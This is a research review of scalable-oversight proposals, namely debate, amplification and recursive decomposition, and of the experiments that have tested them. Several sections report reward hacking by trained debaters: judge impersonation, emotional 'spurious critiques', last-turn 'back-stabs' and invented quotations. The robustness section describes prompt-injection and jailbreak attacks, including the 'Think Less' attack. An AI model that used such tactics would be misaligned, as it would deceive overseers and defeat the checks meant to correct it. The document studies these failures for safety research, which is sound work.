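The May 2026 forum post *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* proposed borrowing rules from competitive human debate, especially American policy debate. These rules might discourage some of the ways models game a debate, but rules of conduct won't help an honest debater who doesn't know where the mistake is.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) asked in *How to Avoid Debate* whether a judge could manage with only one model. They objected that debate needs two models of equal ability, one of which tells the truth. Prover-estimator debate needs debaters of similar ability, but it doesn't assume that either is truthful. It relies on training to make honesty the most rewarding strategy, and whether training will do so is also uncertain.

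Mathematicians have known for decades how a judge can check a single untrusted prover's answers to very hard problems by questioning it, but those methods fail when some steps depend on a black box such as human judgement. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method can work for every such computation. If the result depends on thousands of human judgements and one wrong judgement would change it, a judge with only one prover has to check them all.

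Chen and colleagues therefore limit themselves to robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small share of the human judgements are wrong. Suppose a result depends on 1,000 judgements and would survive up to 50 errors. A dishonest model has to falsify more than 50 judgements to change the result, and a judge who checks 60 at random has about a 95% chance of catching at least one false one. If later questions depended on earlier answers, the model could still cheat by changing the earlier answers to suit the judge's checks. To prevent this, the judge makes the model send checksums of all its questions and answers at the start. Checksums are short summaries that would no longer match if the model changed a question or answer.

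The robustness and stability conditions both rule out conclusions that depend on every small part being right. A second debater still has an advantage when the whole argument is short enough to write out. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob can win by finding a single wrong step among millions and showing it to the judge.

Prover-estimator debate also gave only an average guarantee. Alice does best over many questions by being honest, but the judge may still get particular questions wrong. In July 2026, its designers wrote that they believed this was unavoidable. By October, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026, including Brown-Cohen and Lijie Chen, who had also worked on the earlier version) gave new rules for the same class of problems with a worst-case guarantee. Under these rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so the result no longer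 depends on Bob adapting to a fixed Alice, but an honest debater still needs a stable argument.

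## Tests of decomposition and of isolating inputs

Amplification assumes that people can split hard tasks into parts without losing anything essential. Security amplification also assumes that a group can safely handle a hostile input if each member sees only a small piece of it. Critics doubted both assumptions in 2018, when language models were too weak to test them. Researchers have since built systems that split up tasks in much the same way, though most did so to make models more capable rather than to settle that argument.

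### Early experiments, 2018 to 2021

The puzzles that Christiano and colleagues used in 2018 split perfectly into smaller questions. One puzzle gave the model a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and asked where an item would be after some number of shuffles. To find an item's place after 32 shuffles, the team asks where it is after 16, then where an item in that place goes after 16 more. The program standing in for a person had to answer only about 7,000 queries for this puzzle.

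The researchers also tracked how errors built up. At each level, the team was slightly less accurate than the model was one level below, because the team needed several correct answers at once. The model was also less accurate than the team it imitated. If a model got 99% of the simplest questions right, and each harder question needed two right answers from the level below, accuracy would fall to about 53% after six levels. In the experiment, accuracy on the simplest questions quickly reached almost 100%, which left room for small losses at higher levels.

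Ought, a research organisation, ran experiments with people and no machine learning on factored cognition, its name for solving a problem through small tasks that each make sense without the rest. Participants worked with trees of arguments that relied on direct quotes from a text. Ought expected larger trees, more varied evidence and different guidelines to improve the results. A reader who later asked what had become of the project found the results inconclusive. In a smaller experiment, *solving math problems by relay*, people took short turns at a problem. Few problems have a part that is easy to separate from the rest, but one participant recalled a problem about primes that needed a fast primality test, which somebody could write in ten minutes without understanding the whole problem.

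*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) was the first large test with a language model. It used GPT-3 to summarise novels that averaged over 100,000 words, although the model could read only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time. A fixed program cut each book into sections. The model summarised the sections, then groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary was left. People trained it by writing and comparing summaries at single points in this tree of summaries, without reading the book. Collecting the same feedback on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

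The researchers then tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as some human summaries did, but the model's average was well below the human one. Summaries of whole books also scored much lower than the model's work on any single step, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final text. A model trained on the whole tree did about as well as one trained only on the first few sections and their combined summary.

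Some mistakes came from the decomposition itself. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Dai had predicted in 2018 that an overseer who saw only fragments would often miss a second meaning. Wu and colleagues described a harder case in which resentment between two characters builds up through details that are each too minor to mention in a chapter summary, so a summary of those summaries cannot recover the theme. They wrote that decomposition "could be fundamentally limiting" for this reason.

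A better way of splitting the book might avoid some of these losses, since the program divided it without regard to its content. The study also left out distillation, because the researchers never trained one model to go straight from a book to its summary. People in the study could supervise a large task through its parts, but with a noticeable loss of quality.

### Recursive systems since 2025

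Current models can choose their own decompositions. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long text as a variable in a programming environment instead of showing it to the model directly. The model writes code that searches the text, cuts it up, sends pieces to other models (called helpers here) and combines their replies. The helpers only answer when there is one level of recursion, but they can write code and call their own helpers when there are two or three.

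Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini as its helper, and the open model Qwen3-Coder. One task, OOLONG, involves classifying nearly every line of a long list and combining the results. Another, OOLONG-Pairs, involves nearly every pair of lines. Scores in the table are out of 100.

| Method | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs |
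| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model reads the whole text | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Code but no helpers | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| One level of helpers | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Two levels | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5's score rose with every extra level on these tasks, but on questions about computer code it dropped from 66 to 58 at the third level. Its average over all four tasks in the study rose from about 67 with one level to 71 with three, while Qwen3-Coder's fell from 43 to about 41. Zhang and colleagues attribute this decline to Qwen3-Coder's frequent syntax errors. Once the helpers write code too, they make the same errors, and the failures spread through the tree.

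Helpers also account for only part of the improvement over a single model. On OOLONG-Pairs, more than half of GPT-5's improvement came from letting it write code. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) compares helpers with a method in which the model revises its own code when it seems uncertain. On texts of at least 131,000 tokens, this method could do better than helpers in less time, and recursion added only marginal gains. The two studies are compatible if helpers matter mainly when almost every line needs its own judgement, as in OOLONG-Pairs, because code can't make those judgements.

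The choice of decomposition mattered even more in a test on LongCoT-Mini, a set of problems made of steps that depend on each other. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them working alone, 50.6% as a recursive model, and 65.6% as a recursive model with hints from the researchers about how to split the problems. On the mathematics problems, recursion without hints lowered its score from 26.0% to 5.6%, while recursion with hints raised it to 32.0%. The gain in mathematics thus depended on human advice about decomposition, just as amplification depends on a person to choose good sub-questions.

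A small reproduction gave less favourable results. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, ran two open models on OOLONG texts of up to about 65,000 tokens, half the length that Zhang and colleagues used. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% by reading the whole text, 60.0% with one level of helpers and 55.0% with two. For DeepSeek v3.2, Wang reported 0% without helpers, 42.1% with one level and 33.7% with two. This increase is little evidence that recursion helped, because DeepSeek had found the answers without helpers but failed to put them in the required format.

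Wang also tested a simple search for a "magic number" hidden in a text. Both models always found it when they read the text themselves. With two levels of helpers, DeepSeek found it 70% of the time and took an average of 344.5 seconds instead of 3.6. In one attempt, it ignored the text and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics. Wang ran each condition once on only 20 examples, so the gap between 60% and 55% could come from a single example. The drop from 86.6% to 60.0% is more convincing and suggests that a model that can handle a whole task may do worse when a scaffold makes it split the task up.

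Training can teach a model when to delegate. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), a recursive agent solved 40% of 50 hard research questions, while a single agent solved 24%. On the questions both agents solved, the recursive one took 18 times as long. It used about three levels of delegation on those questions and about four on the ones only it could solve. Recursion can save time when a question splits into independent parts that can run side by side, but these questions evidently didn't split that way.

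Christiano had thought a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal, and relied on distillation to avoid running the whole team. These agents learn to run the team better but still run it for every question, so the slowdown remains.

Even so, the basic structure has become common. According to *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), leading coding and research agents are built from copies of one model that call each other. The paper also cites a finding by Gandhi and colleagues that a model trained with shallow recursion can work in deeper trees. The remaining difficulty in training is a lack of reliable feedback on intermediate steps, which is close to the problem amplification was supposed to solve.

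A theoretical result suggests that experiments with two or three levels may miss most of what recursion could do. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) examines which problems a model could solve if it can hold only a polynomial amount of text at once. A model working alone is limited to P. With unlimited depth, recursion reaches EXPTIME, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. With any fixed depth, it can do no more than a single model that keeps summarising its own work. Like the complexity results for debate, this result describes what is possible in principle and doesn't measure how often a trained model would make mistakes.

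### Correcting errors at every step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, late 2025) shows how far error correction can go when the steps are simple. The experiment used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution usually failed beyond five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves.

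Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to several independent copies of GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model. Each copy received the current position, the previous move and a written strategy, then returned its move and the new position. The system accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other, and it made every move correctly.

Let *p* be the chance that one copy gets a move right, *s* the number of moves and *k* the required lead in votes. If errors are independent and wrong copies all choose the same wrong move, the chance of finishing without a mistake is

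[1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>]<sup>−s</sup>.

Suppose each copy is wrong once in 1,000 moves. The chance of a perfect run is practically zero if the winning move needs a lead of one vote, about 35% if it needs a lead of two, and 99.9% if it needs a lead of three. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so longer tasks need few extra votes. But if each copy makes many moves before a vote, the computation needed rises exponentially with the number of moves per copy, because whole sequences rarely match.

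This is the same arithmetic as in Christiano's reliability amplification, where three copies outvote one that fails at random. The comparison is an inference, since Meyerson and colleagues took their model from error correction in computing. Their results also show that copies can share a mistake, a weakness Christiano expected of voting. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two moves at most. This happened far more often when the researchers accepted long or badly formatted answers. They therefore discarded such answers, which tended to come from confused copies, but one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

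The experiment provides little evidence about whether people can decompose interesting tasks. The researchers defined the steps in advance and put a correct strategy in every prompt, because they wanted to measure how reliably models carry out a plan. They described how to find a good decomposition automatically as an open question. They also acknowledged that a short program could solve the puzzle.

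Leaving a task whole can also lower accuracy. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) takes mathematical and language tasks that a model solves correctly one at a time and puts several into one prompt, unchanged. Accuracy dropped by much more than the error rates on the separate tasks would predict. The failures were concentrated in certain "fragile" tasks, which stayed the same for a given model. Measuring this fragility let the researchers use 43% fewer tokens than running every task separately, with no loss of accuracy. The tasks were independent, so separating them, unlike cutting up a novel, lost no information.

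Tests partly support the objection that tasks can't be decomposed without loss. Wu and colleagues found losses from splitting a text whose meaning depends on the whole, and weaker models often do worse with deeper recursion. But errors don't have to accumulate until the system fails. GPT-5 mostly improved with depth, and voting kept a million simple steps free of mistakes. The more ambitious claim, that people could use decomposition to train models on questions nobody can check, is still untested. The recent studies all use tasks with known answers, and the field mostly uses recursion to answer questions, without the repeated distillation that made amplification a training method.

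### More thinking time as a defence

There is less evidence on security. In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether models that reason before answering become harder to attack when they reason for longer, in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*. They used o1-preview and o1-mini and didn't train either model against the attacks.

In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. One attack filled the passage with examples of such answers. In another, a second model rewrote the passage up to 25 times, using each failed attempt to improve the next. The strongest attack required access to the model's internals and replaced the passage's words with numerical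 inputs optimised to cause the error. The researchers also hid instructions in web pages to make a browsing model output the word "COMPROMISED".

Stronger attacks worked more often, but at a given strength, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Sometimes the rate rose first, apparently because the model needed a minimum amount of reasoning to follow the attacker's pattern.

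Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They averaged 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning settings and 22.6 at the highest. The three settings in between each took about 16, with no clear trend. Attacks found at other settings worked 36% of the time at the lowest setting and 19% at the highest. Christiano measured security by how hard it is to find an attack, and by that measure the extra reasoning roughly doubled security. His scheme would need a similar gain from every round, but these figures don't show that the gain repeats.

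Extra reasoning helped much less when the rules were ambiguous. An attacking model could usually reword a harmful request to sound educational, and it succeeded within a few attempts however long the target model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch between the target model's rules and how the test scored its answers, because the reworded request might no longer break any rule. Their explanation of the scores is reasonable, but the attacker still gets useful information.

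They also found an attack on the defence itself, which they called "Think Less". It gets the model to reason less and then exploits the resulting mistakes. It worked well against o1-mini and less well against o1-preview. The attack on numerical inputs also still worked at the amounts of reasoning they tested if the attacker controlled enough of those inputs.

Any connection between these results and security amplification is an inference. Both approaches spend more computation to make a fixed model harder to attack, without anyone listing its weaknesses first. But in these experiments, the model that decides also reads the whole hostile input, which meta-execution was designed to prevent. Longer reasoning helped models apply rules they already knew, but Zaremba and colleagues said their work didn't address the ability to tell data apart from instructions, which they listed among several conditions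 for a secure model.

More computation may not remove a system's weaknesses, as attacks on the Go program KataGo show. KataGo is superhuman and combines a neural network with search, like AlphaZero, which Christiano had compared with amplification. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes an attacking program that beat a superhuman version of KataGo 97% of the time, after training with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. More search made KataGo harder to exploit, but the attack still worked when KataGo's search ran to 10 million visits, far more than it needs for superhuman play. Similarly, a group of copies of one model might be much stronger than a single copy but keep the same weakness, though a Go program is only a loose analogy for a team that answers questions in words.

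### Keeping hostile text away from the model that decides

Recursive language models are structured much like meta-execution. At first, the top-level model sees only the length of the text, a short excerpt from the beginning, and instructions for accessing the rest. It can send a paragraph to a helper by naming a variable, much as the first copy of the traveller could pass on the letter [blue] without reading it. The helpers' replies also go into variables, and the model sees only the start of anything its code prints.

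This comparison is again an inference. Zhang and colleagues kept the text out of the model's view because long texts make models less accurate, and they measured accuracy and cost, not resistance to attack. The separation is also clearly incomplete, since the top-level model can print any passage and read it. A helper reads the attacker's exact words in its piece of the text and can repeat them in its reply to the top-level model. Zhang and colleagues wrote that ways of adding guardrails to such systems "remain highly underexplored".

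The 2018 objection that meta-execution might run an attacker's program applies more directly to recursive language models, because they normally work by writing and running programs. An attacker who influenced the top-level model's code wouldn't need to hide a computer inside a chain of questions.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* explicitly makes the link to security amplification. In amplification by imitation, the model asks copies of itself questions and has an incentive to avoid ones that are likely to make it fail. But the model may know its own weaknesses well, which makes it highly able to exploit them. FAR AI rated the overall risk as medium and warned that one adversarial answer could "infect" the rest of the tree. The paper supports this with argument rather than experiment. The syntax errors that spread through Qwen3-Coder's helpers show only that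 a fault can spread this way by accident.

The experiments give some evidence about how small the pieces can be. Each copy in the Towers of Hanoi system did its job with very little input, because the position of the disks contained everything it needed. But GPT-3 could not tell a dance from a marriage when given only a single passage of *Pride and Prejudice*. That failure supports Dai's side of the argument about lost competence, at least for language whose meaning depends on context.

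None of these experiments compares attacks on an isolated system with attacks on the same model when it reads everything, so they have not yet tested whether small pieces also make a group harder to manipulate. Longer reasoning does make some attacks harder, which is encouraging for Christiano's general aim but doesn't support the specific mechanism he proposed. The recursive systems that resemble that mechanism hide text from the top-level model for reasons unrelated to security.

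## Tests of debate with human and model judges

Researchers have tested debate much more directly than meta-execution. Since 2022 they have studied debates between people, then between language models, and most recently between models trained to win. The training experiments repeatedly produced judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of being right. They provide much less evidence about obfuscated arguments, because almost nobody has built an experiment where such arguments could easily arise.

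### Debates about a hidden story

In the debates that Barnes and her colleagues ran, the judges knew less physics than the debaters. Most later studies instead let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't, usually one from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this work, describes the usual design. Two debaters read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge hasn't read the story, but the debaters can show certified quotations from it. A judge who guessed would be right half the time. The researchers compare debate with consultancy, which stands in for ordinary training on human ratings. In consultancy, a single adviser has an even chance of arguing for the right or the wrong answer, and nobody replies.

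Results up to 2024 were mixed, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of debate between people didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had more success with strong human debaters, but not with GPT-4. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between models helped judges who couldn't see the text the questions were about. The same year, Kenton and a different group of colleagues got less consistent results when the judge was a weaker model that could see everything the debaters saw.

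Two early projects also trained models to debate. At Anthropic, Radhakrishnan trained debaters and a judge side by side in 2023, but the judge didn't become significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first improvement from this kind of training. Both projects assigned debaters their answers, which were wrong half the time, so the debaters couldn't learn to choose better ones. The studies therefore measured judges' accuracy, and couldn't show whether training on debate makes a model's own answers more truthful.

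They also provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano described as arguments whose flaw neither debater can find. When both debaters have read the whole story, it is hard for the dishonest one to make such an argument. Suppose the question is why a character left town. The dishonest debater claims that the character was running from his debts, and quotes a line in which he owes money. The honest debater has read the same story, so she can find the later page on which he pays the money back and show it to the judge.

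Experimenters can make the judge a weaker model instead of hiding information from it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, compares the two designs. Hiding a text leaves the judge's ability to reason intact. A weaker model may follow arguments so poorly that its verdicts are mostly noise, and the gap between a weak model and a strong one may not resemble the gap between people and a superhuman system. Both designs limit the judge, but obfuscation depends on flaws that the debaters can't find, so neither design produces it by itself.

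### Training debaters who choose their own answers

In the training method proposed in 2018, debaters choose what to defend. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, tried this with difficult problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions. One copy of a model, the proposer, writes a solution. Another copy, the critic, criticises it, and a judge decides whether the solution is valid. In a longer version, the proposer then replies and the critic has the last word. The judge never sees the correct answer and stays fixed while the debaters learn.

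The debaters were copies of the open model Qwen3-30B, and the main judge was a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers mostly wanted to know whether the proposer's solutions became more accurate, because developers would normally use the solution and skip the debate. They compared debate with training against the judge without a critic, which they expected to do worst, and with training on the true answers, which they expected to do best.

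Accuracy on unseen problems rose in every run. With the weaker judge, both versions of debate fell between the other two methods, as the researchers had hoped. With another copy of Qwen3-30B as the judge, all the methods did about equally well, since this judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

Meanwhile, in the longer debates with Llama, the judge's verdicts agreed with the truth much less often after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. Transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, which Wells and colleagues called a "spurious-critique" strategy. In the longer debates the critic also learned a "back-stab", in which it first agreed that the solution appeared correct and then declared it incorrect in its final turn. With the stronger judge, the same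 problem developed more slowly and was less extreme.

A proposer can still improve when the critic is fooling the judge, as long as the judge accepts correct solutions even slightly more often than wrong ones. For example, if the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, the proposer usually loses, but a correct solution is four times as likely to win. If the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything, the proposer can no longer learn from the verdicts, because correct and wrong solutions get the same result.

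Wells and colleagues blamed the rules of the game, under which the critic gains only when the judge rejects the solution, has no incentive to be honest, and speaks last. They suggested penalising the critic whenever the proposer can identify a critique as spurious, or making both sides give their final statements at the same time. They didn't report trying either fix, and they weren't sure whether such fixes would lead to a robust set of rules or just to subtler tricks.

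The gain in accuracy is weak evidence for debate. It comes from a single random seed, and the researchers worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the version without a critic. They also didn't test whether an untrained critic would do equally well. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that the model had nearly mastered these problems before training, and thought this was why Wells and colleagues had limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The evidence of judge hacking is more convincing, because it appeared with both judges and the transcripts show how it worked. A run of 100 steps, with 512 debates in each, cost about $250, so other researchers could repeat the experiment fairly cheaply.

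### A larger experiment with a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more hopeful result from a study of reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit errors in its reward signal instead of doing the task. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) had also used reward hacking to test oversight methods.

Their model was in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their mathematics problems were hard enough that it could still improve a lot at solving them and criticising solutions. The judge was a smaller Gemini model that could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. It voted eight times on each debate. If six votes favoured Alice, who wrote the solution, she received 0.75 points and Bob, the critic, received 0.25.

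When Alice trained without Bob, her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to write in an authoritative tone, declare problems flawed, and insert comments impersonating the judge. She impersonated the judge about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by the 60% mark. The judge's written assessments also became more superficial, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500 and often just repeating Alice's steps.

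Adding Bob prevented most of this. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice reached a slightly higher peak.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the truth. Kenton and colleagues thought it mattered more that accuracy stayed near its peak as training went on. Developers without the true answers can't see when a model starts to get worse, so they can't stop training when it is most accurate.

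But Bob also learned to hack the judge. In early runs with no limit on length, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised Bob for going over. With these limits, Bob pointed out steps that Alice had skipped and claims she hadn't justified, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems. Late in training he rarely conceded, even when he was instructed to confirm correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is probably the default result of training with debate unless developers restrict the players.

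In a shorter account with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argued that Bob doesn't have to be honest. Developers will keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob can act like a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whatever the facts. The argument is reasonable as long as the judge still favours correct solutions. In preliminary runs without limits on Bob's output, however, Alice's accuracy collapsed. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also acknowledged that the limits might prevent Bob from making substantive criticisms. A critic most needs room to explain when a long solution contains one subtle mistake, and 150 words may not be enough.

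Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob began to bluff, inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the question. Giving Alice a turn to reply helped, even though she used it to write in capitals and accuse Bob. Her accuracy rose to nearly what debate had achieved with the ordinary judge. In preliminary tests, the extra turn didn't help the ordinary judge, perhaps because its verdicts were already reliable.

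The researchers also instructed Alice to give wrong answers and, in some runs, instructed Bob to lead the judge to the wrong conclusion. Alice soon ignored her instructions, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win, and her accuracy recovered. Bob kept inventing mistakes when the judge was weak, but Alice still improved. As Kenton and colleagues noted, this is a fairly mild test, because a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to change than one following a prompt.

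Another result is less encouraging for the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. When the researchers used the true answers to reward Bob for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whether Alice was right or wrong, he improved only slowly. But he learned to classify her solutions accurately when they trained him to do that himself. So Bob could learn to recognise a wrong answer more easily than he could learn to convince the judge that it was wrong. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the judge was stubborn or its feedback was noisy. Hard-to-find mistakes could have a similar effect, since Bob can know that an answer is wrong without knowing which step is wrong, but this experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

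### What the opponent contributes

Kenton and colleagues thought it was essential to train Bob, the critic, alongside Alice. In their preliminary runs, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), however, found no measurable benefit from improving the critic.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-N as a substitute for training: a model writes many answers and the experimenters select the ones the judge likes best. For each question, the model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which cost about $500. The main experiments covered 28 questions, divided among programming problems, formal proofs in Lean and visual puzzles.

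On the programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge preferred made accuracy worse. Showing the judge a critique of each solution removed this effect and raised accuracy. Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles, but lowered it on formal proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference on any task.

The two findings may be compatible. Best-of-N can select only from what the model already tends to write, while training can teach Alice new tricks that work on many questions. A critic that doesn't learn may eventually miss them. Arcadia Alignment also said that its sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from better critiques.

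Its critics were also at a disadvantage because they couldn't reason privately before speaking. A critic would often name several supposed flaws and realise they weren't flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to distrust the critic. An honest debater who doesn't know where the mistake is could lose credibility in the same way by guessing.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* examines why an opponent helps. It improves on the 2018 digit experiment by comparing debate with a single adviser, not only with a random choice of pixels. The judge sees four of an image's 36 squares. One agent says what the image shows and reveals squares to support its answer. In debate, an opponent reveals some of the squares.

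When the judge had learned only from random squares, a more capable adviser exploited it more effectively and gave less accurate answers on all six sets of images. Accuracy did not fall this way under debate, but even debate did hardly better than averaging the judge's opinion over many random selections. The researchers then trained the judge on the squares that agents chose to show it. On handwritten digits, a judge who saw only the squares reached 95.8% accuracy with a single adviser and 92.3% in the simplest form of debate. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by limiting how far an agent could exploit a naive judge. The experiment gives little support to the hope from complexity theory that debate lets a judge settle questions otherwise beyond its reach, although four squares of a small image are a very limited test of that.

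*When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy on code, logic and mathematics, without training the models. Debate did better only when the judge was above a certain level of ability, for instance when Claude Opus 4.6 debated before the slightly weaker Opus 4.5. According to an earlier version of the paper, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge responds to criticism by checking the answer instead of taking the critic's word for it. Stronger models were more likely to check, which could explain why emotional language swayed Llama so easily in the experiment by Wells and colleagues.

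Debate mostly helped in these tests by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers, and the first critique provided most of the benefit. The pairs of models that did well came from the same families. *When does debate help a weak judge* notes that a critic may share the blind spots of a judge from its own family, in which case no amount of debate would expose the errors that both miss.

Letting a judge check a few facts can make debate less reliable. In *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, judges who could put a small number of factual queries to a reliable source had a failure rate up to 7.5 percentage points higher than judges who could check nothing. In some of the debates that went wrong, the judge had chosen to check a statement by the honest debater that was true or roughly true. A single check covers only one statement, and the judge can easily read too much into the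 result.

### An attempt at prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models on prover-estimator debate, in which Bob gives probabilities to Alice's subclaims instead of looking for the false one. This should be the most relevant experiment for obfuscated arguments, because the rules were designed to deal with them. They used questions from QuALITY and Llama models with one, three or eight billion parameters. Larger models from OpenAI and Google judged the final subclaims by majority vote.

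Neither debater learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and his probabilities didn't steadily improve, although the researchers trained him directly on the larger models' verdicts. Alice's behaviour hardly changed. In a sample transcript, her subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and Bob gave probabilities close to 50% even though he could read the passage.

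Guan and Hou concluded that the incentives in the theory don't translate into strategies that models can learn by gradient descent, and that scale isn't the only reason. Their evidence doesn't support such a strong claim. They also listed small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among the likely causes of the failure. The eight-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 training rounds.

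Guan and Hou's rules also had Bob give each subclaim its own probability, whereas the theory needs him to give a probability to every combination of subclaims. In the factoring example, he needed those to say that exactly one of Alice's ten subclaims was false. If he instead treated the subclaims as independent and gave each a 90% chance of being true, he would imply a 35% chance that all ten were true when he knows that the chance is zero, and Alice could exploit the difference.

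Guan and Hou acknowledged that they hadn't built any arguments with hidden flaws or measured obfuscation. Their result shows that prover-estimator debate can be hard to get working, but it doesn't show how well the method handles obfuscated arguments, the problem it was designed to solve.

### What a direct test would need

As of October 2026, no one seems to have directly tested obfuscated arguments with model debaters. In the DeepMind experiment, Alice could have hidden a mistake in a long solution, but Bob had one short reply and the debate never narrowed to a particular step. The judge also decided only whether Alice's final answer was correct. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that a judge who noticed a mistake in her reasoning might still have had to solve the problem to find out whether the answer was right.

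A direct test would use false conclusions that the debaters can recognise as false without relying on the arguments for them. Each conclusion would come with a long argument containing very few flawed steps. The experimenters would have to know which steps are flawed and show that a model as capable as the debaters can't find them with the same computing power. Without that check, a debater might fail to find a flaw only because of a bad prompt or a lack of effort.

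The factoring example is a clean way to do this. If the experimenters choose the two large primes themselves, they know which range contains a factor, but the debaters don't. The experimenters could also tell the judge whether any single range contains a factor.

The test would also need honest arguments of similar length and style, because otherwise a judge could pass by rejecting every long argument. The experimenters should report how often the honest side wins under each set of rules, both when the long argument is honest and when it is dishonest.

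Factoring alone wouldn't be enough, because Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might learn to recognise that kind of argument. The experimenters could add physics problems like those from 2020, for which people already believe they can construct obfuscated arguments. They could also train debaters to win on such problems and see whether the models start to construct obfuscated arguments without help. Even if a judge can't recognise these arguments, they might be rare in training, since emotional language and invented quotations are much easier ways to win.

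A participant in one online discussion suggested trying to construct an obfuscated argument about a primality test, to see whether something makes that difficult. If researchers could identify the conditions that make obfuscation possible, they could tell judges when to be suspicious.

### How reliable a debate should be

Researchers also disagree about which results should count as success. In the 2025 discussion of prover-estimator debate, one participant complained that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, so the problem had received too little detailed experimental work.

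Barnes argued for experiments in which well-informed, well-trained human judges engage deeply with each debate, and researchers ask whether the judges reach the correct answer with very high reliability. Researchers more often ask whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. That requires many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Another participant replied that the high standard for reliability had distinguished her 2020 experiments from some later work.

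*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a broadly similar design in which debaters must back up factual claims with evidence, such as a scientific paper or a program the judge can run. The judge should decide with high confidence only after getting a fully satisfactory reason to believe the answer.

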